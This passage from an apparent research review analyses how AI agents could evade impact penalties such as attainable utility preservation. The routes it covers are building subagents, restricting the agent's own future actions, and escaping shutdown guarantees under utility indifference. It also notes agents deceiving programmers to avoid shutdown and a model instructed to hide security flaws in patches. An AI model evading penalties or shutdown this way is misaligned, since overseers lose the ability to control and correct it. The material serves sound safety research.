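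Step 3 needs two further assumptions. The subagent must be able to remove itself without leaving a trace, or to help or hinder its maker by just enough to bring Q_R back to its old value. Its ordinary behaviour must also yield no more of any auxiliary reward than the maker could have earned alone. If it yielded more, the maker's best way to pursue R would be to do nothing and let the subagent earn it, and Q_R(s, build) would rise. Armstrong thinks a suitable behaviour very likely exists. This is plausible for auxiliary functions drawn at random, since an agent pursuing R₀ will seldom earn more of R than an agent pursuing R itself. It is less plausible if the designer picked the auxiliary functions with subagents in mind.

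The subagent must also be able to tell what its maker is pursuing. A reader of Armstrong's post objected that this amounts to mind-reading, which the formal model doesn't allow because what happens next in a Markov decision process depends on the maker's action, not its policy. Armstrong replied that the subagent needs no insight into its maker. The maker can program it to get out of the way if the maker starts to move, which is an ordinary event in the environment.

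The first example in his series, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, shows how much power a subagent can gain. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a blue button at the end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain devices that permanently let a robot teleport. The designers don't want the agent to have this power, so they add an auxiliary function that gives a large reward Ω for standing on a red button, which a robot can reach only by teleporting.

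An agent k turns away from a device could collect Ω · γᵏ⁺¹ for the auxiliary function. At γ = 0.95, moving from two turns away to one raises this from 0.857 Ω to 0.903 Ω. With Ω = 100 and a penalty weight of 1, that move incurs a penalty of about 4.5, which is more than the reward for the blue button. The agent therefore zigzags down the corridor, always staying two turns from the nearest device, and the penalty works as intended.

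If materials for a subagent are within reach, the agent can build one without changing its own distance from the devices. The agent then does nothing forever, while the subagent walks to a device and teleports to the blue button. This plan is faster if the walk takes three turns longer than building the subagent.

### The cost of assembly

Building a real subagent takes many steps, and the agent can incur a penalty at any of them. For example, a nearly finished robot that the agent can still program for any purpose would help with many auxiliary goals, so having one raises the agent's attainable utility.

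In the gridworlds, the maker avoids this by assembling the body without legs, hardwiring the program as early as possible, and attaching the legs last. The robot can then never be used for any purpose except the one programmed into it. Armstrong's general rule is to design the policy first and build the subagent around it.

He says this part of his argument is the most open to criticism. For cases beyond the examples, he argues only that nobody has proved penalty-free assembly impossible, so a superintelligent agent could probably manage it in most situations. This is much weaker than the four-step argument for the finished subagent, because the lack of an impossibility proof doesn't show that a suitable order of assembly usually exists. Building the subagent also uses up parts and may block the maker's path, and the subagent has to compensate for both.

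The loophole can matter even if the penalty isn't zero. Almost anything useful that an agent does will change some attainable utilities, so a designer who wants any work done must set λ low enough to permit some penalty. Building a subagent then only has to incur a smaller penalty than other ways of doing the job. Armstrong also suggests that an intelligent subagent could adjust its maker's attainable utilities more precisely than any ordinary action can. If he is right, the penalty itself would give the agent a reason to build one.

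### What rollouts change

Inaction rollouts help the penalty capture a subagent's effects. In comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna objected that Armstrong's argument should not be judged against a stepwise baseline without rollouts, because that baseline misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents. With rollouts, the penalty compares two branches. In the first, the maker builds the subagent and then does nothing for k steps. In the second, the maker does nothing for k + 1 steps. The subagent is present only in the first branch, so if it achieves any auxiliary reward, the difference appears in the penalty.

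Krakovna added that a designer could choose the auxiliary functions to make this happen. One of them might reward every state except the one before the subagent's creation. The branch without the subagent stays in that state, while the branch with it soon leaves.

Armstrong answered that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent is created. This restricts what the subagent does, but not what it is able to do. In the corridor example, the subagent can't press the red button without causing a penalty, but it can still acquire the power to teleport. Krakovna agreed that the baseline changes and added that the agent may have another reason to change it. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so stepwise rollouts can penalize the driver again for each turn of the wheel. Handing over to a subagent would end those repeated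 penalties.

A subagent can evade the penalty more easily if the rollouts imagine its maker following a policy π₀ that involves more than doing nothing. The maker can program the subagent to protect the maker's attainable utility for as long as the maker follows π₀, and to do as it likes once the maker deviates. In reality the maker does nothing, so the subagent is soon free. This doesn't work if π₀ *is* doing nothing, because the subagent can't tell the imagined case from the real one. A designer should therefore use inaction for both the baseline and the rollouts. The next question is how much a full inaction baseline can prevent.

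### Twenty-eight turns or nineteen

Armstrong uses a second gridworld to show how a subagent can cancel the penalty. A robot gets a reward the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. The single auxiliary function, R, gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. At the start, the agent is 8 turns from the red button, so its attainable utility for R is γ⁸. If it does nothing, that value stays the same, so the baseline is γ⁸ at every later time.

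Armstrong first counts only gains in power, so the penalty is zero as long as the agent stays at least 8 turns from the red button, which keeps its attainable utility for R at or below γ⁸. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, while a long, winding corridor avoids it but takes 28 turns. Once a robot has gone through a one-way door in front of the blue button, it can't turn back towards the red one.

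Suppose γ = 0.95 and building a subagent takes 10 turns and incurs no penalty. If the penalty has a high weight, an agent acting alone takes the long corridor, but a subagent can take the short one, which needs only 9 turns.

| Plan | Turns until a robot presses the blue button | Discounted reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the long corridor | 28 | 0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24 | 0 |
| The agent builds a subagent, which takes the short corridor | 10 + 9 = 19 | 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38 | 0 |

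Building is the better plan whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns.

The subagent walks past the red button without causing a penalty. From the square next to the button, the subagent could press it in one move, so its *own* attainable utility for R is γ, or 0.95. But the penalty uses the maker's attainable utility, which is what the maker could achieve if it switched to pursuing R. The maker is still 8 turns away from the button, so its attainable utility is still γ⁸, or about 0.66.

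Armstrong objects to the seemingly natural fix of adding the subagent's power to the calculation, because the penalty would then have to identify subagents in advance and work out which policies each of them could have followed. A subagent may be too simple for this to make sense, such as a machine programmed only to move straight ahead or a boulder that the agent has set rolling. One can't sensibly ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. Armstrong sees no principled difference between the boulder's momentum and the machine's program as reasons for not turning.

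To avoid the penalty, the maker must build a subagent that it can't command. If the subagent next to the red button obeyed orders, the maker could pursue R by shouting "go south". The maker's attainable utility for R would then rise to 0.95, which is 0.29 above the baseline, and the penalty would apply. The penalty therefore rewards the maker for giving up control of the subagent, even though the usual worry about powerful machines is that their makers will lose control of them.

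If the designer removes the one-way door, taking the long corridor also incurs a penalty. A robot that reaches the blue button can now turn back, so the last part of the route is within 8 turns of the red button. Every way of pressing the blue button in person then incurs some penalty, while staying at home and sending a subagent still incurs none. Even if building the subagent incurred a small penalty, that plan could still have the lowest total.

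### The restriction that remains

The subagent is still constrained under the inaction baseline. Suppose the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, so that any robot using the corridor has to step on it. The maker could then pursue R by waiting for the subagent to reach the button. As the subagent approaches, the maker's attainable utility rises from γ⁷ to 1, and so does the penalty. To avoid this, the subagent has to take the long way round. That may still be worth it, because without the door the maker would be penalized even for taking the long way.

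The subagent must therefore avoid increasing the auxiliary reward, while the maker must avoid being able to increase it. In a variant of the example, the auxiliary function gives a reward only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. A subagent can cross the button by pausing there for one extra turn, so that it spends two turns on the button and gets no reward. The maker can't cross this way, because its penalty depends on the reward it could get by pursuing the auxiliary function, and a robot close to the button could always stay on it for just one turn.

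The auxiliary functions determine how tight the remaining restriction is. In the corridor example, the subagent must never press the red button, but it can still become a teleporter. Armstrong argues that unless the designer picks functions that react to any expansion of power, a subagent could probably become very powerful without visibly increasing any of them, and could then take control of them.

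### Losing power is harder to hide

AUP also penalizes losses of power, and building a subagent doesn't avoid that part of the penalty. Armstrong changes the layout so that the agent starts 15 turns from the red button and can only give a subagent legs by giving up its own. Without legs, the agent can no longer reach the button, so its attainable utility for R falls from γ¹⁵ to zero, a loss of about 0.46 at γ = 0.95.

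An independent subagent can't make up for this loss. If it stays away from the red button, the loss remains. If it presses the button within 15 turns, there is no penalty until then, but the button gives a reward only once. After that, no reward is left to attain, so the penalty begins and never stops. An *obedient* subagent solves the problem because its maker can still order it to press the button. But the two robots together have then kept the ability that the penalty was meant to preserve.

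The difference between gains and losses can be proved in general. Let b be the baseline value for some auxiliary function. Let M be the most the maker could obtain by changing its own behaviour while the subagent responds as programmed. Let P be the most the two could obtain if they worked together to maximise that function. P is at least as large as M, because the two can always do what the maker and its programmed subagent would have done.

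- *Losses.* The penalty is max(0, b − M). Since P ≥ M, the pair's loss, max(0, b − P), can't be larger. Keeping the maker's penalty low therefore keeps the pair's loss of power low.
- *Gains.* The penalty is max(0, M − b). The pair's gain, max(0, P − b), can be far larger, so a low penalty says nothing about it. The penalty does limit the reward v that the two robots actually bring about, since v can't exceed M.

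Under AUP's full penalty, the pair must meet both conditions, staying able to raise each auxiliary reward to its baseline level without actually raising it above that level. Armstrong thinks this is easy to arrange, much as a person can keep little cash in their pocket while carrying a bank card. He adds that it would have been better for low impact if the restriction on losing power had failed instead of the one on gaining it.

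### Three measures compared

The way AUP fails suggests that a different measure might do better. Relative reachability and an older proposal, twenty billion questions, are useful to compare with AUP.

Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if y is out of reach. Relative reachability compares the present state s with the baseline state s′:

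d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(0, reachability of y from s′ − reachability of y from s)

If breaking a vase cuts off a quarter of all states that were reachable with certainty, and γ = 1, the penalty is 0.25. Breaking many vases cuts off more states and raises the penalty. The measure has the same form as AUP, with one auxiliary goal for each state of the world, but it counts only losses, so it performed badly on the off-switch board, where the agent gains options by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five of their boards with a stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains, but the penalty for gains is the part a subagent can evade.

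Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed *twenty billion questions*. A designer lists millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be one possible combination of values for all of them. The penalty is the largest difference, over all V, between two probabilities:

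max over V of |P(V | the AI is turned on) − P(V | the AI is never turned on)|

Nobody has to measure the facts, because the AI estimates both probabilities itself. The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of these facts. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI might be able to set every variable to any value it chose, so the measure has to detect the AI's growing power before it reaches that point.

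Armstrong calls AUP and relative reachability *indexical* because they measure what a particular agent could attain or reach. Twenty billion questions is non-indexical because it refers only to the world, so a change in the Shanghai stock exchange counts the same whether the agent, its subagent or a boulder caused it. His results for the three measures are as follows.

| Measure | Does it refer to a particular agent? | What it charges for | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does a subagent cancel the penalty under the stepwise baseline, without rollouts? | Under the inaction baseline? |
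|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | yes | gains and losses of ability | probably | yes | mostly |
| Relative reachability | yes | losses of ability | yes | yes | no |
| Twenty billion questions | no | changes in the world | yes | yes | no |

A "Yes" in the fourth column doesn't count against a measure. Twenty billion questions lets the agent build a subagent because a robot sitting in a workshop doesn't affect the stock exchange, but the penalty applies in full once the robot does something that matters. AUP is marked "Mostly" because its restriction on actual behaviour still applies.

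The last column depends on whether a measure penalizes gains or losses. Armstrong points out in *Subagents and impact measures*, his post of summary tables, that relative reachability would have AUP's weakness if it penalized gains, and that AUP would escape it if it penalized only losses. He still thinks the result is more damaging to AUP, because AUP was meant to stop an agent from becoming powerful and a subagent mostly defeats that purpose. Relative reachability was meant to keep the agent able to reach many states, and it still does.

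In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) accept this division but doubt that relative reachability remains effective. A subagent can make the agent more powerful without incurring a penalty, and a sufficiently powerful agent can change the world a great deal while keeping every state reachable. The "no" in the table is then formally correct, but the penalty no longer prevents large impacts. They expect an increase in power to weaken twenty billion questions less, because that measure counts large changes even if the agent could reverse them.

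Naiff and Goel also point out that an agent might persuade a human to act for it instead of building anything. The human's abilities, like a robot's, don't count toward the agent's attainable utility. Preventing the agent from building machines would therefore not be enough if it could still talk to people.

### An agent that restricts itself

Armstrong's most general conclusion is that an agent can lower AUP's penalty by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent *could* do from now on. This doesn't require a subagent. Suppose the robot in the second gridworld could lock its steering so that it can't turn while walking. It could then walk straight down the short corridor past the red button. Because it couldn't turn aside to press the button at any point along the way, its attainable utility for R would never rise above the baseline.

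The restriction can be physical, a change to the agent's own program, or a loss of some future options. Goal preservation doesn't prevent this, because a realistic agent would restrict its own actions to serve the goal it already has, which includes the penalty.

The most extreme version combines both methods. The agent builds a subagent around itself and stays confined inside it. The subagent commits to obeying the agent in certain circumstances, which keeps the agent's attainable utilities at their baseline levels, but the agent never gives an order. The result is in effect the original agent with a weaker penalty.

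All these examples need a richer set of actions than was available on the boards where Alexander Turner and colleagues tested AUP. In a comment on the corridor example, Turner accepted it as valid but said it implicitly enlarges the action space, since the agent can now make requests of its subagent and program it with arbitrary policies, including ones that depend on past events and not just the present state. Armstrong agreed that this was worth stating explicitly, but replied that his description already included these abilities, because it lets the robot's arms manipulate anything in the eight squares around it.

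## Can the penalty be repaired?

Armstrong's subagent exploits the difference between the auxiliary goals, which the penalty tracks, and the main goal, which the agent pursues. In 2020 Alexander Turner, who devised AUP, proposed to remove this difference by measuring the agent's power with its own reward function, R, instead of the auxiliary goals.

### The agent's own reward as the measure

If the auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent is switched on, a subagent can prevent any change in the agent's measured ability to survive while the agent becomes far better at pursuing R. This does not work if R is itself the auxiliary function, because the two abilities are then the same.

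Turner made three further changes. He left the immediate reward out of the comparison, since otherwise the agent would incur a penalty simply for earning reward. He also replaced the divisor. The old one grew with the agent's power and so shrank the penalty, whereas the new one is the amount that the agent loses by doing nothing for one step instead of acting optimally. Finally, he penalised only gains, which leaves the agent free to use up a one-off opportunity or to follow a mild plan that makes it less powerful. The result is

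penalty(s, a) = λ · max(0, E[V∗(s′)] − E[V∗(s″)]) / (V∗(s) − Q∗(s, ∅))

Here s′ is the state after action a, s″ is the state after doing nothing, and V∗ and Q∗ are the optimal values for R. If the divisor is zero, doing nothing is optimal, and the agent does nothing.

In the example of the worker-agent with the stop button, the agent has ten days, stops for good after day 2, and can spend a day building a machine that carries on without it. If it builds on day 1, it can still expect 10 units. If it waits, it can expect 8, because it can build on day 2 instead. The difference is 2 and the divisor is 10 − 8 = 2, so the penalty for building is λ. Working also leaves the agent expecting 8 units, so it incurs no penalty. Building and then working is therefore worth 10 − λ, while working on both days is worth 2. If λ is above 8, the agent works on both days and never builds.

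That is the behaviour the designers want. But the penalty for building doesn't grow with what the machine produces, so if the machine ran until day 1,000, λ would have to exceed 998. Turner advises starting with a very large λ and lowering it slowly until the agent does something useful, which would work here.

The agent maximises R minus the penalty, not R, so a critic might ask whether its ability to get *that* could soar while its ability to get R stayed level. Turner answered with a bound. Write V_R for the optimal value under R and V_AUP for the optimal value under the penalised reward. Then in every state

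V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s)

because the penalty is never negative, so every policy earns at least as much R as penalised reward. If V_R stays low, V_AUP must stay low too. A subagent that cancelled the penalty by holding V_R level would also hold down everything the agent could hope to gain, and Turner asked why the agent would build it at all. He allowed one exception. The agent might want a subagent to smooth out small fluctuations in its attainable utility, and he counted this incentive among the main remaining problems.

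### What the off-switch test measured

Turner tested the revised penalty on the off-switch board. The earlier model-free agent, which used no rollouts, disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. Turner (2022) explains this threshold in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero and incurs a penalty of λ, so the net reward is 1 − λ. The revised agent resisted correction only when λ was 0.125 or less, so it accepts shutdown over a wider range of values of λ.

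This is weak evidence. The AUP agent that planned with rollouts had already passed the same board at λ = 0.67. An agent that never does anything also passes, because reaching the goal requires disabling the switch.

The revised penalty pushes the agent towards doing nothing here. Suppose that neither the optimal action nor waiting gives an immediate reward. The divisor is then γ times the gain in the numerator, so the penalty is λ/γ however small the gain is. With γ near 1, the total penalty over k such steps outweighs a reward of 1 at the end once λ exceeds about 1/k. A threshold of 0.125 would correspond to eight steps. Turner attributed the penalty on this board to the agent's optimal walk before the goal, so the agent may be giving up on the goal rather than respecting the switch.

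Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised the general form of this problem. Turner's slogan was that the agent should optimise its objective without becoming more able to optimise it. Shah replied that planning over time largely consists of getting into a better position, so he couldn't see a difference between the two except for actions with an immediate payoff. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but will lose his job if he expands capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, or switch to a supplier whose steel leads to fewer defects. Turner thought these were good questions but didn't settle them.

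Victoria Krakovna expected the agent either to do nothing or simply to optimise R, depending on λ. She suggested a test in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. At some setting, a good penalty should make the agent put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world. The worker-agent does the equivalent, but only because it gets the reward for each unit of work on the day it does the work.

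### A subagent worth as much a turn later

Armstrong's reply to Turner criticizes the comparison with inaction rather than the choice of reward. Suppose a subagent takes three turns to build, and building it is close to the best way of getting R.

1. The maker writes the program first. If the subagent is ready on time, it must hold its maker still for one turn and only then pursue R. If it is ready a turn late, it pursues R at once.
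2. If the maker keeps building, the subagent is ready after turn 3, both robots lose turn 4, and the subagent starts on R in turn 5.
3. If the maker pauses for a turn, the subagent is ready after turn 4 and also starts on R in turn 5.
4. Building and pausing therefore leave the maker with the same expected R. The numerator is zero, and so is the penalty.
5. Once the subagent is running, the maker does nothing forever and never incurs a penalty again.

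The words "close to" matter because if no option were better than pausing, the divisor would also be zero, and under Turner's rule the agent would do nothing.

Turner's bound holds throughout, but it restrains the agent only if something keeps V_R low. Here V_R is equally high whether the maker builds or pauses, so the bound does not restrain the agent.

Turner said he basically agreed with Armstrong's broader diagnosis, that an agent can undermine AUP whenever it can restrict its own future actions, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive. But he disputed that the problem is fatal. He pointed out that critics had declared AUP doomed before, and each time the fault had turned out to be a fixable design choice. That record is also a reason for doubt, since the latest fix moved the loophole from the auxiliary functions to the definition of inaction. Turner later accepted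 that his equations don't work as well as he would like, and he writes in the thesis that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. He has also added a warning to the 2020 proposal that it mistakenly treats reward functions as an agent's goals.

### Side effects that bring no power

Krakovna's main objection was that the revised penalty abandons AUP's original purpose. Random auxiliary functions have a fair chance of covering outcomes that people care about, but the agent's own reward does not. If it did, an impact penalty would be unnecessary.

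In her example, an AI designs viruses in a laboratory and earns reward for each new design. A virus escapes by accident and kills most life on Earth. The pandemic doesn't make the AI any better at designing viruses, so the penalty doesn't apply, though it would apply if the AI read a biology textbook.

Turner's defence rests on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, the idea that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe *because* they give agents a reason to seek power. If so, an agent that doesn't want power has little reason to cause a catastrophe. He agreed that the revised penalty would do badly at preventing ordinary side effects, for instance in SafeLife, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life. He said he was instead concerned with a superintelligent agent that avoids breaking vases while people can still punish it and then takes over. Krakovna doubted the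 conjecture, noting that pandemics and accidental nuclear war don't require anyone to seize power.

Her example seems decisive against using the revised penalty alone, because a penalty on gaining power addresses only motives, and accidents can happen without one. To protect against both accidents and deliberate attempts to gain power, a designer would have to bring back the auxiliary functions, which would also bring back the original loophole.

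### Making the agent pay at the moment of creation

Krakovna preferred to keep varied auxiliary functions and use inaction rollouts, which penalise the agent, when it creates a subagent, for the subagent's later effects on the auxiliary rewards.

Krakovna's example is an auxiliary function that rewards every state except the one before the subagent's creation. In a comment under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong objected that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he feels is an unsolvable problem. Krakovna replied that the designer only has to recognise one state, which can be the starting state, and needn't tell the others apart. She is right that her function doesn't refer to agents, but this also means it can't single out subagents. An agent that takes one step to the left and stays there has also left the starting state, and it incurs much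 the same penalty.

This gives more weight to Armstrong's second point, that creating a subagent must incur a *larger* penalty than not creating one. A subagent can adjust its maker's attainable utilities very precisely, so the plan that includes it may still have the lowest penalty. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and said she had only meant to show that creating a subagent is penalized.

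She also agreed with Armstrong that creating a subagent in effect swaps the stepwise baseline for an inaction baseline. One motive for the swap is to escape the repeated penalties that rollouts can impose, as on the driver on the winding road. She regarded these penalties as a general defect of rollouts that needs fixing. Fixing it would remove that motive but not the other, which is that an inaction baseline restricts what the subagent does without restricting its power. In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong also considers a stricter penalty that resembles an inaction baseline starting when the subagent is created. If the penalty's rollouts are based on a policy that the maker doesn't actually follow, the subagent is almost unconstrained as soon as it notices the difference.

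### The boulder

The most direct repair would close the loophole by adding the subagent's power to the penalty. The maker would then incur a penalty when its subagent walked past the red button.

To calculate that penalty, the designer has to decide what the subagent *could* have done. The rolling boulder in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows why this is hard. Its momentum stops it from turning south towards the button, just as a hardwired robot's program stops the robot from turning.

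If "could" covers only what an object can do as it is, the boulder and the robot each have one possible course, so neither adds to the agent's power and the penalty stays at zero. If "could" also covers what the object would have done had the agent made it differently, then the robot could have turned south, but a boulder could also have gone another way if the agent had pushed it differently. The agent would then incur a penalty for nearly everything it sets in motion. A repair along these lines needs a definition of "subagent" that includes the robot and excludes the boulder. In a footnote to *In theory*, Armstrong calls detecting subagents a hard problem and suggests that the states in the model therefore don't record whether one exists. A theorem can stipulate which actions create agents, but the designer of a robot with working arms has no list of those actions.

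A partial definition might still help. Suppose the penalty counted only machines that choose between options by predicting the results. In a gridworld, the agent could evade the penalty by working out the whole route beforehand and hardwiring it into a subagent. In an unpredictable world, a long project would be much harder to hardwire, so a subagent worth building would more often be one that plans, which the penalty would count.

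A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, questioned how much freedom the subagent gains in Armstrong's corridor example. A subagent that has to offset every change in its maker's attainable utilities might have little room left to act. The reviewer also pointed out that, once subagents are possible, an agent's attainable utility may depend mostly on which subagents it could still build. If a single-purpose robot is easier to make than a general one, and there is time or material for only one, building the general robot lowers the agent's prospects for every auxiliary goal. The penalty could then be large enough to rule out building it.

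Armstrong replied that the subagent is not committed to offsetting anything. It pursues the same penalised goal as its maker, but the penalty still refers to the maker and so constrains the subagent only mildly. He also pointed to the construction in *In theory*, where the subagent has to follow a set policy for only one turn. That answers the doubt for a stepwise baseline without rollouts. Under an inaction baseline, the restriction lasts as long as the penalty does, and the reviewer's point about materials is strong, because AUP handles losses of ability better than gains. The maker would have to build a general robot that it can take apart or give orders to.

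### A calibrated version for language models

AUP's formula has found a new use in the oversight of language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the attainable utilities with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. Each overseer i gives a score qᵢ to every action that the main agent proposes and to a cautious baseline action a₀. The penalty is

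Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

and the system picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λ · Δ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own rating.

Turner and colleagues left λ for the designer to choose. Overman and Bayati adjust it after every step, according to the loss ℓ, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the outcome was:

new λ = old λ + η · (ℓ − α)

α is the rate of bad outcomes that the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one outcome with the full loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless outcome lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless outcomes to cancel a bad one, so λ holds steady when one outcome in 20 is bad. The theorem states that the average loss up to time t is at most α plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/(t + 1), even if an adversary picks the states.

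In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, the experimenters told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. The quickest patch, which never contained a planted flaw, was the baseline.

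| Rule for choosing the patch | Deployed patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rates follow the targets closely, mostly because of the update rule. The theorem requires only that the overseers score every other proposal at least slightly differently from the baseline. Using the most thorough patch for a random 9% of issues and the baseline for the rest would, on average, deploy flaws at the same 5.0% rate and solve about 13.5% of issues. Compared with that, the overseers' judgement added less than one percentage point to the share of issues solved.

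Adjusting λ has a clearer benefit when conditions change. Overman and Bayati compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ in a gridworld where the risk of harming animals varied with the season. The calibrated agent earned a total reward of 70, against 62 for the fixed-λ agent, at nearly equal rates of harm (22.9% and 22.5%).

The theorem does not mention created agents. It requires finite sets of states and actions, a system that observes each loss, and a baseline action with zero loss in every state. A finite action set could include a "build" action, and an overseer might well object to it, which is an advantage over scores that track only the maker's abilities. The problem arises when a subagent is already running and the main agent falls back on the baseline. If the loss includes harm that the subagent does, the baseline no longer has zero loss, and the theorem doesn't apply. If the loss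 covers only the main agent's actions, the theorem holds but leaves out the subagent's harm. Raising λ can't help in either case, because λ affects only the main agent's choices.

A guarantee about averages would be a poor defence here anyway, because an agent only needs to build a subagent once. One bad step in 300 is well within a 5% target. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

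## Why can a shutdown guarantee fail once an agent builds other agents?

If an impact penalty fails, the operators can still try to switch the agent off. In the worker-agent example, the button stopped the agent, but the machine it had built went on producing. Because that agent cared only about units of product, its designers might give it a second goal that takes over when someone presses the button and heavily penalizes any machine still running. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) showed that, under a leading proposal for joining the two goals, the agent still won't give up anything, however little, to make its machines stoppable.

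### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function U. The programmers have one function, U_N, for the agent's normal work and another, U_S, that favours safe shutdown. They want to combine the two into a U with these properties:

1. If someone presses the shutdown button, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
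3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The fourth requirement is essential because an agent can meet the other four and still leave behind a machine that nobody can stop. Some later work omits it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires that, in specified circumstances, agents shut down on request and don't try to prevent such requests, but it treats the preservation of safety measures as outside its scope. The worker-agent would pass that test because it stopped when someone pressed the button and never tried to prevent the press.

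Soares and colleagues think that adding a penalty to U_N for building agents without shutdown buttons is generally unsatisfactory. The agent would still gain from a successor that keeps working, so it would have a reason to search for designs the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to search for such designs.

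### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

In the model, the agent takes an action a₁, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a final action a₂. The first action can build other agents, so the action set is not fixed. U_S has to depend on a₁ as well as a₂, because the agent's own hardware can shut down while something it built earlier keeps running.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this goes wrong if the two utilities are badly balanced. If shutting down is worth too little, the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely, for example by deceiving the programmers. If shutting down is worth too much, the agent will give up some utility to make a press more likely, and it might do deliberate harm to provoke one. Balancing the two values at the start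 doesn't help for long. If the agent then wins the lottery, for example, it can expect more utility from carrying on, which gives it a new reason to avoid shutdown.

*Utility indifference*, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, recalculates the balance for every first action:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

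The correction term f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Because f doesn't depend on a₂, it is constant after a press, so the agent chooses the action that scores highest under U_S and shuts down. Before a press, the agent expects the same total utility, E[U_N | no press; a₁], whether or not a press comes, so it won't give up any U_N to change the chance of one.

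The formula doesn't fully satisfy the second and third requirements. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula values this plan at 10 and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix this, but they expected the problem with subagents to be harder.

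### Why the correction term excuses an unstoppable machine

In their example, an agent is about to start a construction project and has to write the software that controls the heavy machinery. The agent can include a function that safely stops the machinery when someone presses the button. Suppose that writing this function lowers U_N by 1 unit, and that leaving the machinery running after a press lowers U_S by 1,000 units.

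| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 100 | 0 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the button | 101 | −1,000 | 101 + 1,000 = 1,101 | 101 |

The agent reaches the wrong choice as follows:

1. Software that ignores the button lowers the expected U_S after a press by 1,000.
2. The correction term subtracts expected U_S, so it rises by the same 1,000, and the damage cancels out.
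3. The correction term also includes the U_N that the agent would have earned without a press. Skipping the stop function raises this by 1.
4. Skipping the function is therefore worth 1 more whether or not somebody presses the button, and the agent skips it.

A harsher U_S makes no difference, because even if it deducted a million units for runaway machinery, the correction would grow to match. Under the general theorem, the agent prefers any action that gains it some U_N, however small the gain and however low the action scores under U_S. If including the stop function did not reduce U_N, the agent would be indifferent to including it and might still leave it out.

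The same calculation applies when the agent changes itself. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains that a self-modifying agent won't keep its shutdown function, because the correction offsets the disaster that would follow from removing that function. The article's rule of thumb is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

Until someone presses the shutdown button, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximises U_N and believes nobody will press it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists ignorance, where an agent acts as if a certain event won't happen, as a separate approach to corrigibility, and reports Armstrong's result that ignorance is equivalent to indifference in a certain sense. An agent that ignores the possibility of shutdown has no reason to resist it, but also no reason to prepare for it.

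Soares and colleagues see a conflict here between the fourth and fifth requirements. A true U_N maximiser would skip the stop function to gain 1 unit, so an agent that strictly follows the fifth requirement must skip it too. Some sacrifice of U_N must be acceptable, but nobody has said how much. The sacrifice can't be unlimited, because the agent might then spend most of its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

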